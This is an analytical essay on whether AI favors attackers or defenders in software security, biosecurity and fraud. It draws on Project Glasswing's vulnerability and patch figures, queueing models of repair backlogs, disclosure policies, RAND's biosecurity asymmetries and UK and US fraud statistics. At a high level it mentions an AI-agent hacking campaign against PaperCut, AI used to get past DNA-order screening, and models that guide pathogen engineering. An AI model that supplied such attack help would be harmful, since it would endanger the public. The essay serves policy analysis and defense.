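A search can find flaws, but it can't establish that none remain. Formal verification can rule out particular kinds of flaw. A programmer states a property that the software should have, such as never reading memory it isn't allowed to access, and writes a mathematical proof that the property holds. A computer then checks every step of the proof. In principle, this has an enormous advantage over testing, because the proof covers every possible input. A program that reads 100 bytes has more than 10^240 possible inputs, and a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

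The obstacle to formal verification was the labor it required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's project with a partner called Theorem, in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared components programmers use to build larger programs. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

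If code is proven free of a certain kind of flaw, an attacker won't find one, whichever model they use and however long they search. New code still needs new proofs, but if AI can write them easily, a project could refuse any change that doesn't come with one.

The proofs so far are too narrow to show that a whole library is secure. For a library used with RISC-V chips, they show that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A larger input might still cause one. The test programs also do one thing at a time, while several of the Firefox bugs occurred only when two parts of the browser acted in a particular order. A browser is far larger and more complicated than a typical library.

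A proof about memory doesn't rule out other mistakes. A program can handle memory perfectly and still show one customer another customer's bank statement, because someone wrote the wrong rule about who may see what. A proof can exclude that mistake only if someone states the right rule. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the rest of the system, such as the chip the software runs on. Firefox has a sandbox for code from other developers, which checks values before passing them to the trusted part of the browser. One of the bugs in Mozilla's sample was a gap in those checks.

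Many attacks don't need a flaw in a program. A thief with a stolen password can log in to fully verified software, and proofs about a program's code would not have fixed the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range.

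## Finding flaws faster than they can be fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Mozilla controls most of this process for Firefox because it searches the code, writes the patches and sends them to users' computers. For most other software, these steps depend on people who work for different organizations or for none.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

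When an AI model searches an open-source library for flaws, it first produces candidates, which are parts of the code that may be unsafe. A security researcher tries to reproduce each problem, checks whether an attacker could reach it and rates how serious it is. The researcher then reports it privately to the library's maintainers, who are often volunteers. If the maintainers agree that it is a flaw, they write a patch, test it and release a new version. Companies that use the library in their products then have to adopt that version, and their customers have to install the updated products.

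AI has made the first step much cheaper, while the later ones still take a lot of people's time. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate the costs. If a search costs G and produces N candidates, checking them all costs V, and a share π turn out to be real, then each confirmed flaw costs

(G + V) / (N × π)

Suppose a search costs $5,000 and produces 1,000 candidate flaws, and an expert who charges $100 an hour needs an hour to check each one. If 90 percent are real, each confirmed flaw costs about $117, and a free search would lower that only to about $111. If 10 percent are real, each confirmed flaw costs $1,050, so reducing false alarms can save far more than making the search cheaper. These figures exclude the cost of writing, reviewing and releasing patches. Pesoli and colleagues expect the strain to be worst in open source,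 where AI multiplies the reports without adding maintainers or funding.

### Project Glasswing

The largest public test of this process is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly because safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. The partners maintain software that much of the internet relies on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

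It published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6 percent as real flaws and 62.4 percent as both real and serious. Most of the 23,019 candidates were still unchecked.

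Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Its policy gave maintainers 90 days before it published a flaw, and they were still early in that period. Anthropic was also probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Finally, maintainers were overloaded, partly by the many poor AI-generated reports they received from other people, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

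Later figures help to weigh these explanations. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings at every level of severity, with these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Who does it | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Find a candidate** | Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| **Check it** | Six outside security firms | 6,376, of which 6,009 were valid |
| **Report it** | The firms, or Anthropic directly | 5,087 |
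| **Acknowledge the report** | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| **Release a patch** | Maintainers | 629 |
| **Install the patch** | Users and network administrators | No count |

More than half of the reports did not go through the outside check, so some are false alarms. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed comparable totals of 1,596 vulnerabilities reported and 97 patched. The share with a known patch has since doubled from 6 to 12 percent. But over the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day and the number of known patches by about three.

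All 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 had passed the 90-day mark well before November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, 60 percent would still have had no known patch. Some of the reports were probably duplicates or mistakes, and some patches are missing from the count, but a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation. The shortage of people seems more important. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, which would be manageable if each maintainer had only a few.

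Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after releasing a scanning tool for business customers, Anthropic counted more than 2,100 vulnerabilities patched with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says open source is slower largely because it depends on volunteers and on coordination between strangers.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge removed even more of the human work, and one competing system patched about four in five of the planted flaws it found. In Glasswing, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. We can learn little from this comparison about which AI writes better patches, because nobody in the competition had to persuade a busy volunteer that the flaws were real.

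### VulnCheck's audit

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compares Anthropic's claims with the company's ledger, a public record of individual findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information to help companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it stands to gain if customers think a long list of flaws is of little use without that information. Anthropic stands to gain from long lists because it sells both the models and the scanning tools.

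Garrity found that the ledger marked only 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, or 0.8 percent. That percentage is unfairly low, because most of the findings were candidates that nobody had checked or reported. Maintainers had fixed 9 percent of the roughly 2,300 findings that the ledger listed as reported or fixed.

The two public counts of patches also disagreed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 when the ledger showed 202, and by November the gap had widened to 629 against 217. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lower count to argue that the project had added only 15 fixes in two months, while the dashboard's total rose by 208. But VulnCheck's own research found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. This suggests that the ledger misses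 many fixes, although a flaw can enter the catalog before anyone has patched it.

VulnCheck's claim about severity is better supported. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent high or critical. Maintainers with more reports than they can handle need ratings to decide what to fix first, and ratings that put about nine flaws in ten in the top two categories give them little help.

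VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is less convincing. Duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the increase is evidence of poor sorting, not of rediscovery. Better evidence for VulnCheck's concern is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic told them.

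Anthropic's figure of 94.2 percent valid findings is also easy to misread, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine others. Those reports came from a newer Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review, so they don't contradict the outside firms' results, but they show how much work the firms had been saving maintainers.

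Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that the company was asking for trust while withholding details. The ledger only partly addresses this complaint. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the original report, so once the report is published, outsiders can check that nobody altered it. Until then, they can't judge whether the flaw matters.

### When repairs can't keep up

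If confirmed flaws arrive faster than people can fix them, the backlog grows. Suppose a team receives eight flaws a week and can fix ten. AI then raises the number arriving to 30 and the number the team can fix to 15. The backlog now grows by 15 a week and reaches 300 after 20 weeks. If the team fixes flaws in the order they arrive, a new one then has to wait 20 weeks, even though the team is fixing nearly twice as many a week as before.

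Long delays begin before a team is overloaded. Cosandal and colleagues treat flaws as arriving at random at a rate γ and joining a queue, where the defender repairs them in order at an average rate μ. The average time from the defender's discovery of a flaw to its repair is then

1 / (μ − γ)

For a team that can fix ten flaws a week, the delays are:

| New flaws per week | Average time to repair |
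|---|---|
| 8 | half a week |
| 9 | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks |
| 10 or more | grows without limit |

A backlog of reported flaws can add to the danger, even though the flaws were in the software before anyone reported them. If a defender's model can find a flaw with little effort, an attacker's model probably can too. A long queue also makes it easier to overlook the worst flaws.

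Faghani includes both effects in a model of a company's network. The time during which attackers can exploit a known flaw is the time needed to repair it minus the time needed to build an exploit. If a repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI lets attackers build exploits four times as fast, in 5 days, the exposure rises to 25 days. Halving the repair time to 15 days brings it back to 10. If repairs are also four times as fast as they were originally, taking 7.5 days, the exposure falls to 2.5 days. Speeding up both equally therefore shortens each period of exposure, although attackers may also do more damage per day.

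For the quality of sorting, Faghani uses the formula

Q = 1 / (1 + s(L − 1))

where L is the number of arriving flaws divided by the number that staff can properly assess, and s is how badly overload affects their judgment. Q stays at one while L is below one. If s is one and flaws arrive at three times the manageable rate, Q falls to a third, and the model counts each unrepaired flaw as three times as dangerous.

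Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which an intruder can spread from one to the next, more easily where repairs are overdue. The repair backlog and the damage both grew as the rate at which flaws were discovered rose from one to ten times its original level. At eight times the original rate, in a network with a few highly connected hubs, the risk score was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with connections between systems weakened by 60 percent, and 0.623 with both. The paper's abstract emphasizes separating systems more than repairing them faster, but in this test faster repair lowered the risk score much more. The network and all its rates are artificial, so the scores are not estimates for any real company.

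Cosandal and colleagues ask how a defender should divide its effort between finding and fixing flaws. In their model, the defender first needs enough repair capacity to match the arrival of new flaws, and should then split the rest equally between discovery and repair. Suppose new flaws appear at a rate of 0.3 a week and the defender's rates of discovery and repair can add up to 0.7. The best choice is 0.2 for discovery and 0.5 for repair, so a flaw survives for an average of ten weeks, five before discovery and five after. Moving 0.1 from repair to discovery raises the average to more than 13 weeks, even though the defender finds flaws sooner.

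The equal split assumes that raising either rate costs the same. AI has made discovery much cheaper, so a defender can now spend most of its budget on repair. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company had added about 150 organizations to the project and would shift its support from finding flaws toward disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

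### Disclosure deadlines

A researcher who reports a flaw usually sets a date for making it public, partly so that the software's maker can't ignore it. The deadline has typically been 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens it to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027, and to 45 days for others. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

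Anthropic explains that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. In 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris measured a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 percent a year, which gave a secret flaw about a 5 percent chance of being rediscovered within 90 days. At a hypothetical rate of 1 percent a day, the chance of rediscovery would be 26 percent within 30 days and 60 percent within 90.

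Shorter deadlines protect users if maintainers can meet them, but otherwise publication exposes flaws that attackers can still exploit. Anthropic already has serious findings past the old 90-day limit and is giving the maintainers another 30 days before publishing them. It tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by attaching a patch to its reports where possible and agreeing on a pace before sending many reports to one project. It also allows more time for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

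### What a patch gives away

Releasing a patch also creates a risk, because anyone can compare the new version of a program with the old one and work out what was wrong. Models that read code well make this comparison faster. With open-source software, the change may be visible as soon as a maintainer makes it, before most users can install the new version. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45, but this does not hide the patch itself.

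Suppose half of the unpatched users install a patch each week. If attackers need two weeks to turn the patch into an exploit, 25 percent of users are still exposed when the attackers finish. If attackers need one day, 91 percent of users are still exposed.

Google's policy allows for this delay by giving a company 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch before Google publishes the details (Willis, 2025). In 2025, Google also began naming the affected product about a week after each report, without describing the flaw. This warns companies that build on the product to expect a patch.

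Data on real attacks show some acceleration, though less than might be expected. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities that the company added to its list of those known to be exploited. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9 to 23.4 percent.

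| Time from publication to first known attack | Share of the 495 |
|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 29.9% |

In VulnCheck's figures, about 61 percent of the flaws had been public for more than a month before the first known attack. Installing patches quickly, if they were available, would probably have prevented many of those attacks, but it could not have prevented attacks that came before the flaws were made public. The true delays may be shorter than those in the table, because some attacks go unnoticed for a long time.

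Attackers also seem to be exploiting more flaws. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Some attacks are now very fast. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which someone used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a printer-management program. The agents developed and tested the exploits, broke into their first system within four hours, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

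Meanwhile, the people who install patches have more flaws to deal with. In a later report on the second quarter of 2026, Rapid7 (2026) found that disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws had doubled in a year to 8,539, or about 94 a day. No organization uses all the affected software, but a large one has to work out which flaws apply to it. If software makers release patches faster, the backlog can therefore shift to the customers who have to install them.

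### How defenders could catch up

At the pace of the past six months, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports in Anthropic's dashboard that have no known patch, even if no more arrived. At ten times that pace, they would need about four and a half months.

AI could supply much of that increase. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic says they also use it to check new code before release. But maintainers also have to review, test and release each patch. Suppose that takes two hours, and writing the patch takes another two. If AI writes the patch instantly, a maintainer can handle twice as many flaws, which isn't enough if discovery has become ten times as fast. If AI also cuts the remaining two hours to 15 minutes, the maintainer can handle 16 times as many. The patches and tests would have to be good enough for a maintainer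 to approve after a brief review.

Automatic updates shorten the delay between a patch's release and its installation. If half of the remaining users receive a patch each day instead of each week, fewer than 1 percent are still exposed after a week. Some attacks will still come before the patch, since 89 percent of users would be exposed after four hours, but attackers will have far fewer targets. Browsers and phones already update automatically. Hospitals and factories may have good reason to test each update first, because, as Chismon warns, a bad patch can damage a live system. Trailing-edge organizations may not install updates at all.

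The flood of reports may also be temporary. If it comes mostly from a backlog of old flaws, as the Chrome figures suggest, and developers check new code before releasing it, new reports will eventually fall to a number maintainers can handle. How much damage attackers do before then depends on how quickly patches reach users. Schneier's optimism about defensive AI also depends on defenders being able to both patch flaws and distribute the patches quickly.

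Organizations can also protect themselves while they wait for a patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs, because these help no matter which flaw an intruder used.

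## Why the balance differs between cyberattack, biology and fraud

A general-purpose model can help with an intrusion, a disease outbreak or a fraud, but attackers and defenders face different obstacles in each. A software maker can send the same patch to a billion computers, but nobody can update a billion immune systems that way, or the judgment of everyone who answers a phone.

| | Software | Biology | Fraud |
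|---|---|---|---|
| **Can defenders cover the whole attack surface?** | Perhaps, if they fix flaws faster than new ones appear | Not one disease at a time, but some protections work against many diseases | Not by training people, but banks can check payments |
| **How fast can they repair a weakness?** | Hours to months | Often months or years for a new vaccine or drug | Payment rules can change quickly, habits slowly |
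| **What physical things does an attacker need?** | A computer | Materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill | A phone or computer, and a way to receive money |
| **Can anyone undo the harm?** | Often, with backups, but not the theft of secrets | Not deaths | Sometimes, if a bank freezes or refunds the money |

### Why biology may favor attackers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites a study that suggests offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity. That study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio et al., RAND Corporation, August 2025), is not mainly about AI. It describes five asymmetries, four of which favor attackers (summarized in Turner 2025, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*).

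A disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions. An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an altered one, and defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can fail many times, but one failure of defense could be catastrophic. Defenders have the advantage of more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. According to the RAND study, this advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

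These are good reasons to expect defenders to struggle once an outbreak has begun, but they don't measure the balance. The cost comparison leaves out the attacker's chance of success. If an attempt cost $500,000 and one in 1,000 worked, each success would cost $500 million on average. Much of the defensive spending also protects people from natural outbreaks, so it would be worthwhile even if nobody attacked. As in hacking, attackers can keep trying only until someone catches them.

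Other writers give reasons why better AI might not close the gap. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that repairing life takes deeper understanding than damaging it, and that only defenders have to worry about safety. A vaccine, for example, must do very little harm because it is given to healthy people. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw once they understand it, but doctors still can't cure infections caused by many viruses they understand.

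Defenders also have fewer chances to practice in biology than in cybersecurity. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) describes how banks hire experts to break into their computers and recommend improvements. Health officials can run exercises, but they can't release a dangerous disease to see which precautions fail.

### What stands in an attacker's way

Knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which a 2025 OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, described earlier, novices with AI models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and unlimited attempts. A real attacker would have to arrange all of this without attracting attention.

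That trial used models from mid-2025, and other evidence suggests a larger effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports that in the company's measurements from the same period, models perhaps doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas (*The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026). The trial's plausible range included a doubling, so the two results are compatible. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Someone with that guidance would still need a laboratory and materials.

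A biological attack requires materials, so defenders can intervene before anyone is harmed. Companies that make genetic material to order can check requests for anything dangerous. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing the genetic sequence of a historic pandemic virus, and points out that no US federal rule required them to screen orders. This gap is serious, but closing it doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. A Microsoft team that used AI to get past screening then helped fix it, though The Washington Times (2025) quotes an expert who doubts that the fix is enough.

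### How defenders could gain ground in biology

The case for defense relies on slowing an outbreak long enough for treatments and vaccines to arrive. Suppose that health officials detect an outbreak when 100 people have caught the disease, that infections double every five days, and that a vaccine takes 100 days to develop and distribute. The table shows how many people would have caught it by then.

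| Response | Doublings before the vaccine | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days, no other measures | 20 | about 100 million |
| Vaccine in 50 days, no other measures | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Vaccine in 100 days, with measures that slow doubling to every 25 days | 4 | 1,600 |

The figures are invented, and a real outbreak would slow as people became immune or changed their behavior. But they show that slowing the disease can prevent more infections than getting a vaccine in half the time. In the same example, noticing the outbreak ten days sooner would cut the number of infections at that point by three quarters.

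Masks, cleaner indoor air and isolation of the sick can slow many diseases, including new ones. This weakens the argument that defenders must prepare separately for every pathogen. These measures also don't have to stop every infection, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If the average would otherwise be three, precautions have to prevent more than two thirds of infections. Three independent measures that each prevent 40 percent would together prevent 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent.

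One remaining flaw may be enough for an attack on software to succeed, but defenders can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone, although they can't save everyone who catches the disease before the epidemic ends. This depends on people having protective equipment and using it. It doesn't help against an agent that doesn't spread from person to person, but an attack with such an agent can't grow by itself.

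AI can help detect biological threats. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes models that recognize pathogens in genetic data, choose where to test wastewater and predict which mutations might escape existing immunity. It also warns that these systems can miss threats because of gaps in the data and uneven coverage. A model won't detect an outbreak in a city that nobody monitors.

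Designing a vaccine faster has a similar limit. If design takes ten of the 100 days, a model that did it instantly would still leave 90 days of testing, manufacturing and distribution. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) accordingly recommends investing in factories, rapid testing of treatments and more agile regulation instead of relying on software to predict which biological designs are dangerous.

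Amodei supports many of these defenses but expects prevention to remain the main protection for now, because governments rarely respond quickly enough to avoid most of the damage. That seems right, since much of the case for defense depends on equipment and institutions that countries would have to build before an attack, while a model that helps an attacker may already be available. Grey and Segerie (2025) add in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people cannot learn from a disaster that humanity doesn't recover from, which is a reason for caution about the worst cases.

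### Fraud and the limits of training

A fraudster who can persuade someone to send money or reveal a password doesn't need a flaw in a program. Everyone who can do either is a potential target. AI makes it easier to write a convincing message, imitate a relative's voice or keep up long conversations with hundreds of people at once.

Training helps individuals but can't protect a whole organization. Suppose fraudsters contact all 1,000 employees of a company, and training reduces each one's chance of being fooled from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The average number fooled falls from 50 to five, but the chance that at least one is fooled is still more than 99 percent. Training also becomes less effective as employees get tired, forget it or leave, whereas a software patch stays installed.

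A payment check can protect the company even after the fraud has fooled someone. Suppose a second employee must confirm every new bank account by calling a number already on file. If this stops 95 percent of false payments, the average number that go through falls from five to 0.25. Most frauds for money end with a transfer, so defenders who check transfers have much less to cover than if they tried to block every kind of deception.

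British figures for 2025 suggest how well this works. Payment Expert (2026) and Neopay both summarize them from data published by the industry group UK Finance. Unauthorized fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission, is counted separately from authorized push payment fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer.

| | Unauthorized fraud | Authorized push payment fraud |
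|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 3.81 million | 248,070 |
| **Losses** | £703.4 million | £576.4 million |
| **Change in losses from 2024** | down 5% | up 19% |
| **Average loss per case** | about £185 | about £2,320 |

Banks and card companies prevented another £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud, or about 70 percent of what criminals attempted. The number of unauthorized cases rose, but losses fell. Authentication does less against authorized fraud, because the customer really is the one making the payment. The bank has to work out whether the customer is being deceived, perhaps by someone who has spent weeks gaining their trust. According to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK fraud losses reach four-year high*, 66 percent of authorized frauds begin online and 17 percent through phone networks, so online platforms and phone companies often have a chance to intervene before the bank does.

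Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorized fraud, up to £85,000. The PSR (2026), Britain's payments regulator, reports that victims got back 88 percent of the losses covered by the rules in the first 18 months. But nearly a third of claims fell outside the rules. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports that banks returned £354.3 million in 2025, about 61 percent of all losses from authorized fraud and roughly the same share as in 2024.

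Reimbursement makes the harm more reversible for victims, but the fraudster usually keeps the money and the bank bears the loss. Banks therefore have a reason to stop suspicious payments, though UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that reimbursement "is not stopping" the fraud. UK Finance's members have an interest in this conclusion because they pay for the reimbursements and want social media companies to face tougher duties, but the rise in losses supports it.

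American losses are much larger. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* shows that people reported $20.9 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the 2025 total. An FBI team that tries to stop transfers of stolen money froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in its cases, or 58 percent, according to Security Point Break (2026). That is a good result for those victims, but the frozen money equals less than 4 percent of reported fraud losses.

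It is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that more than 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the total. The true figure may be higher, because many victims can't tell that a message or voice came from a model. But some of the frauds that used AI would have succeeded without it.

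### Whether attackers will choose the weakest domain

When software security improves, attackers who could also use biology or fraud may just switch to one of those. A general-purpose model makes this more plausible, because a hacker who knows little about fraud can ask the same model for help with it.

Some evidence suggests that criminals adapt this way within fraud. Which?, a British consumer organization, notes a sharp increase in authorized fraud, particularly through international transfers and transfers within the same bank. The reimbursement rules cover neither, so banks have less reason to block them. Criminals may have switched to these transfers because they were easier, but such fraud may also have grown for other reasons.

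A criminal who only wants money chooses the crime with the highest expected profit, pV − C. Suppose hacking earns $3,000 a week and fraud earns $2,500. If better software reduces the profit from hacking to $1,000, the criminal switches to fraud and loses only $500 a week, but the harm to victims may fall by much more. If the hacking cost its victims $20,000 a week in lost work and repairs, and the fraud costs them only the $2,500 stolen, the harm falls by 87.5 percent. Ransomware often does far more damage than the criminals earn, as WannaCry did. However, the switch could make things worse if the new victims were less able to bear the loss.

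Hacking and fraud are also connected. In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate a company's email account to redirect its payments. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $3 billion in losses from it in 2025. Better software security prevents some of this fraud by keeping criminals out of real accounts, and better checks on payments reduce what they can earn if they get in. Protecting one domain can therefore make another safer instead of just diverting attackers to it.

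The argument is much weaker for biology. A criminal who can no longer steal card numbers has little reason to start an epidemic, which is slow, dangerous to the attacker and hard to profit from. Spies who can't hack into a company to steal its designs can bribe an employee instead, but a pathogen wouldn't help them. Unlike hacking, a biological attack also requires materials and months of physical work, even with help from a model.

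Amodei thinks cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people, so someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might prefer biology whether or not software is secure. He says few people might try a biological attack because the disease could infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular people, and the work takes patience. But he considers this weak protection, since terrorists have sometimes spent years preparing an attack.

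States can choose among many more kinds of attack, and a defense against one kind can make another more attractive. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt. 1* imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders. A hostile neighbor has avoided using biological weapons because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that risk, so a biological attack becomes more attractive. This is a thought experiment, and real walls don't reliably stop diseases.

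The same essay tries averaging the balances of different conflicts but says that weighting them by expected harm might be better. A simple average would be misleading for general-purpose models, because a large improvement in protection against card fraud could outweigh a small increase in pandemic risk, even if a pandemic would do far more harm.

Differences between domains are a reason to set different rules for each. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for spreading technology widely where it favors defense, and restricting it where it favors offense and misuse could be catastrophic. Providers can apply different rules within a single model. Amodei describes filters that block answers about biological weapons and add nearly 5 percent to the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for those answers than for help finding flaws in their own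 code, so blocking the answers harms defenders less than blocking that help would.

Filters don't control models that people run themselves, and Bengio and colleagues report that most specialized AI tools for biology have open weights. Another option is to restrict the data these tools learn from. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal to give legitimate scientists access to the most sensitive biological data while limiting everyone else's. Much biological data is open because sharing it helps researchers find treatments, so overly broad restrictions would also slow the development of defenses.

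## How to tell whether the balance has moved

To set different rules for fields that favor attack and fields that favor defense, governments and developers have to know which side each field favors and notice when that changes. The usual measures are models' scores on hacking tests, the number of flaws researchers discover and the number of attacks, all of which can rise even while attacking becomes harder.

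### Why common indicators mislead

A high benchmark score doesn't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more, because both can use the ability it measures. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that finding new flaws and breaking into networks are dual-use tasks, so a model that defenders find very good at them could probably help attackers a lot too.

Scores also become uninformative once models solve nearly every task. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months." Irregular and other companies have built new tests, but these measure performance on offensive tasks, so scores would rise even if models were improving just as quickly at defense.

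The number of flaws discovered mostly reflects how hard people are searching. Microsoft's monthly security update fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities in June 2026 and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Microsoft had unveiled MDASH, an AI system that searches for flaws, in May. Its programmers are unlikely to have made three times as many mistakes in a month, so most of the flaws fixed in July probably already existed in June, and customers who installed the July update were safer than before.

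Published exploits are also hard to count. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that by mid-August, VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, 87 percent of their total for all of 2025. But the most common reason they reject an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no exploit code. Fake exploits written by AI are now common for well-known flaws.

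Counts of attacks depend on how many people want to attack, how many targets they have and how many victims report them. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts in one year and 10 percent succeed, causing 100 breaches. The next year they make 3,000 attempts and 5 percent succeed, causing 150. Breaches have risen by half, although each attempt is half as likely to work. Arresting a large gang could reduce attacks without making any company harder to break into.

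Another way to judge the balance is to ask experts. Cybersecurity Dive reports a survey in which 57 percent of respondents said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. More than eight in ten also said AI would very likely improve every defensive capability the survey asked about. These answers are compatible, but they are opinions about a contest experts can't observe much better than anyone else. Garfinkel and Dafoe warned in War on the Rocks that past attempts to forecast changes in the balance often failed.

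### What a good measure would hold fixed

A better approach, suggested by Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio-for-success, is to choose a defender, a goal and a chance of success, and then find out what the attack costs. For example, one could estimate each year what an attacker must spend for an even chance of stealing a specific file from a specific company.

The result depends on what "the same defender" means. A company could keep last year's defenses or spend last year's budget on this year's tools. The figures in this table are invented:

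| What stays the same | Attacker's cost last year | Attacker's cost this year | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's defenses | $10,000 | $2,000 | Progress in attack |
| The company's budget, spent on current tools | $10,000 | $12,000 | The balance at that budget |
| Nothing, because testers use whatever a typical company has | $10,000 | $5,000 | How exposed companies are now |

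In this example, attack tools have become much better, the balance has moved slightly toward defense, and a typical company is in more danger because it hasn't kept up. Someone who saw only one row could reach the wrong conclusion about the other two.

AISI's cyber ranges provide something like the first row. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range at a median cost of $168 per run, but nobody was defending it. To fill in the second row, AISI could give a defending team a fixed budget and current models, and raise the attacker's budget until the attacker succeeded half the time. This would be the computer version of Lynn-Jones's mock battles in the desert. One range wouldn't represent every network, and the test would need skilled people on both sides, but repeating it each year would show a trend.

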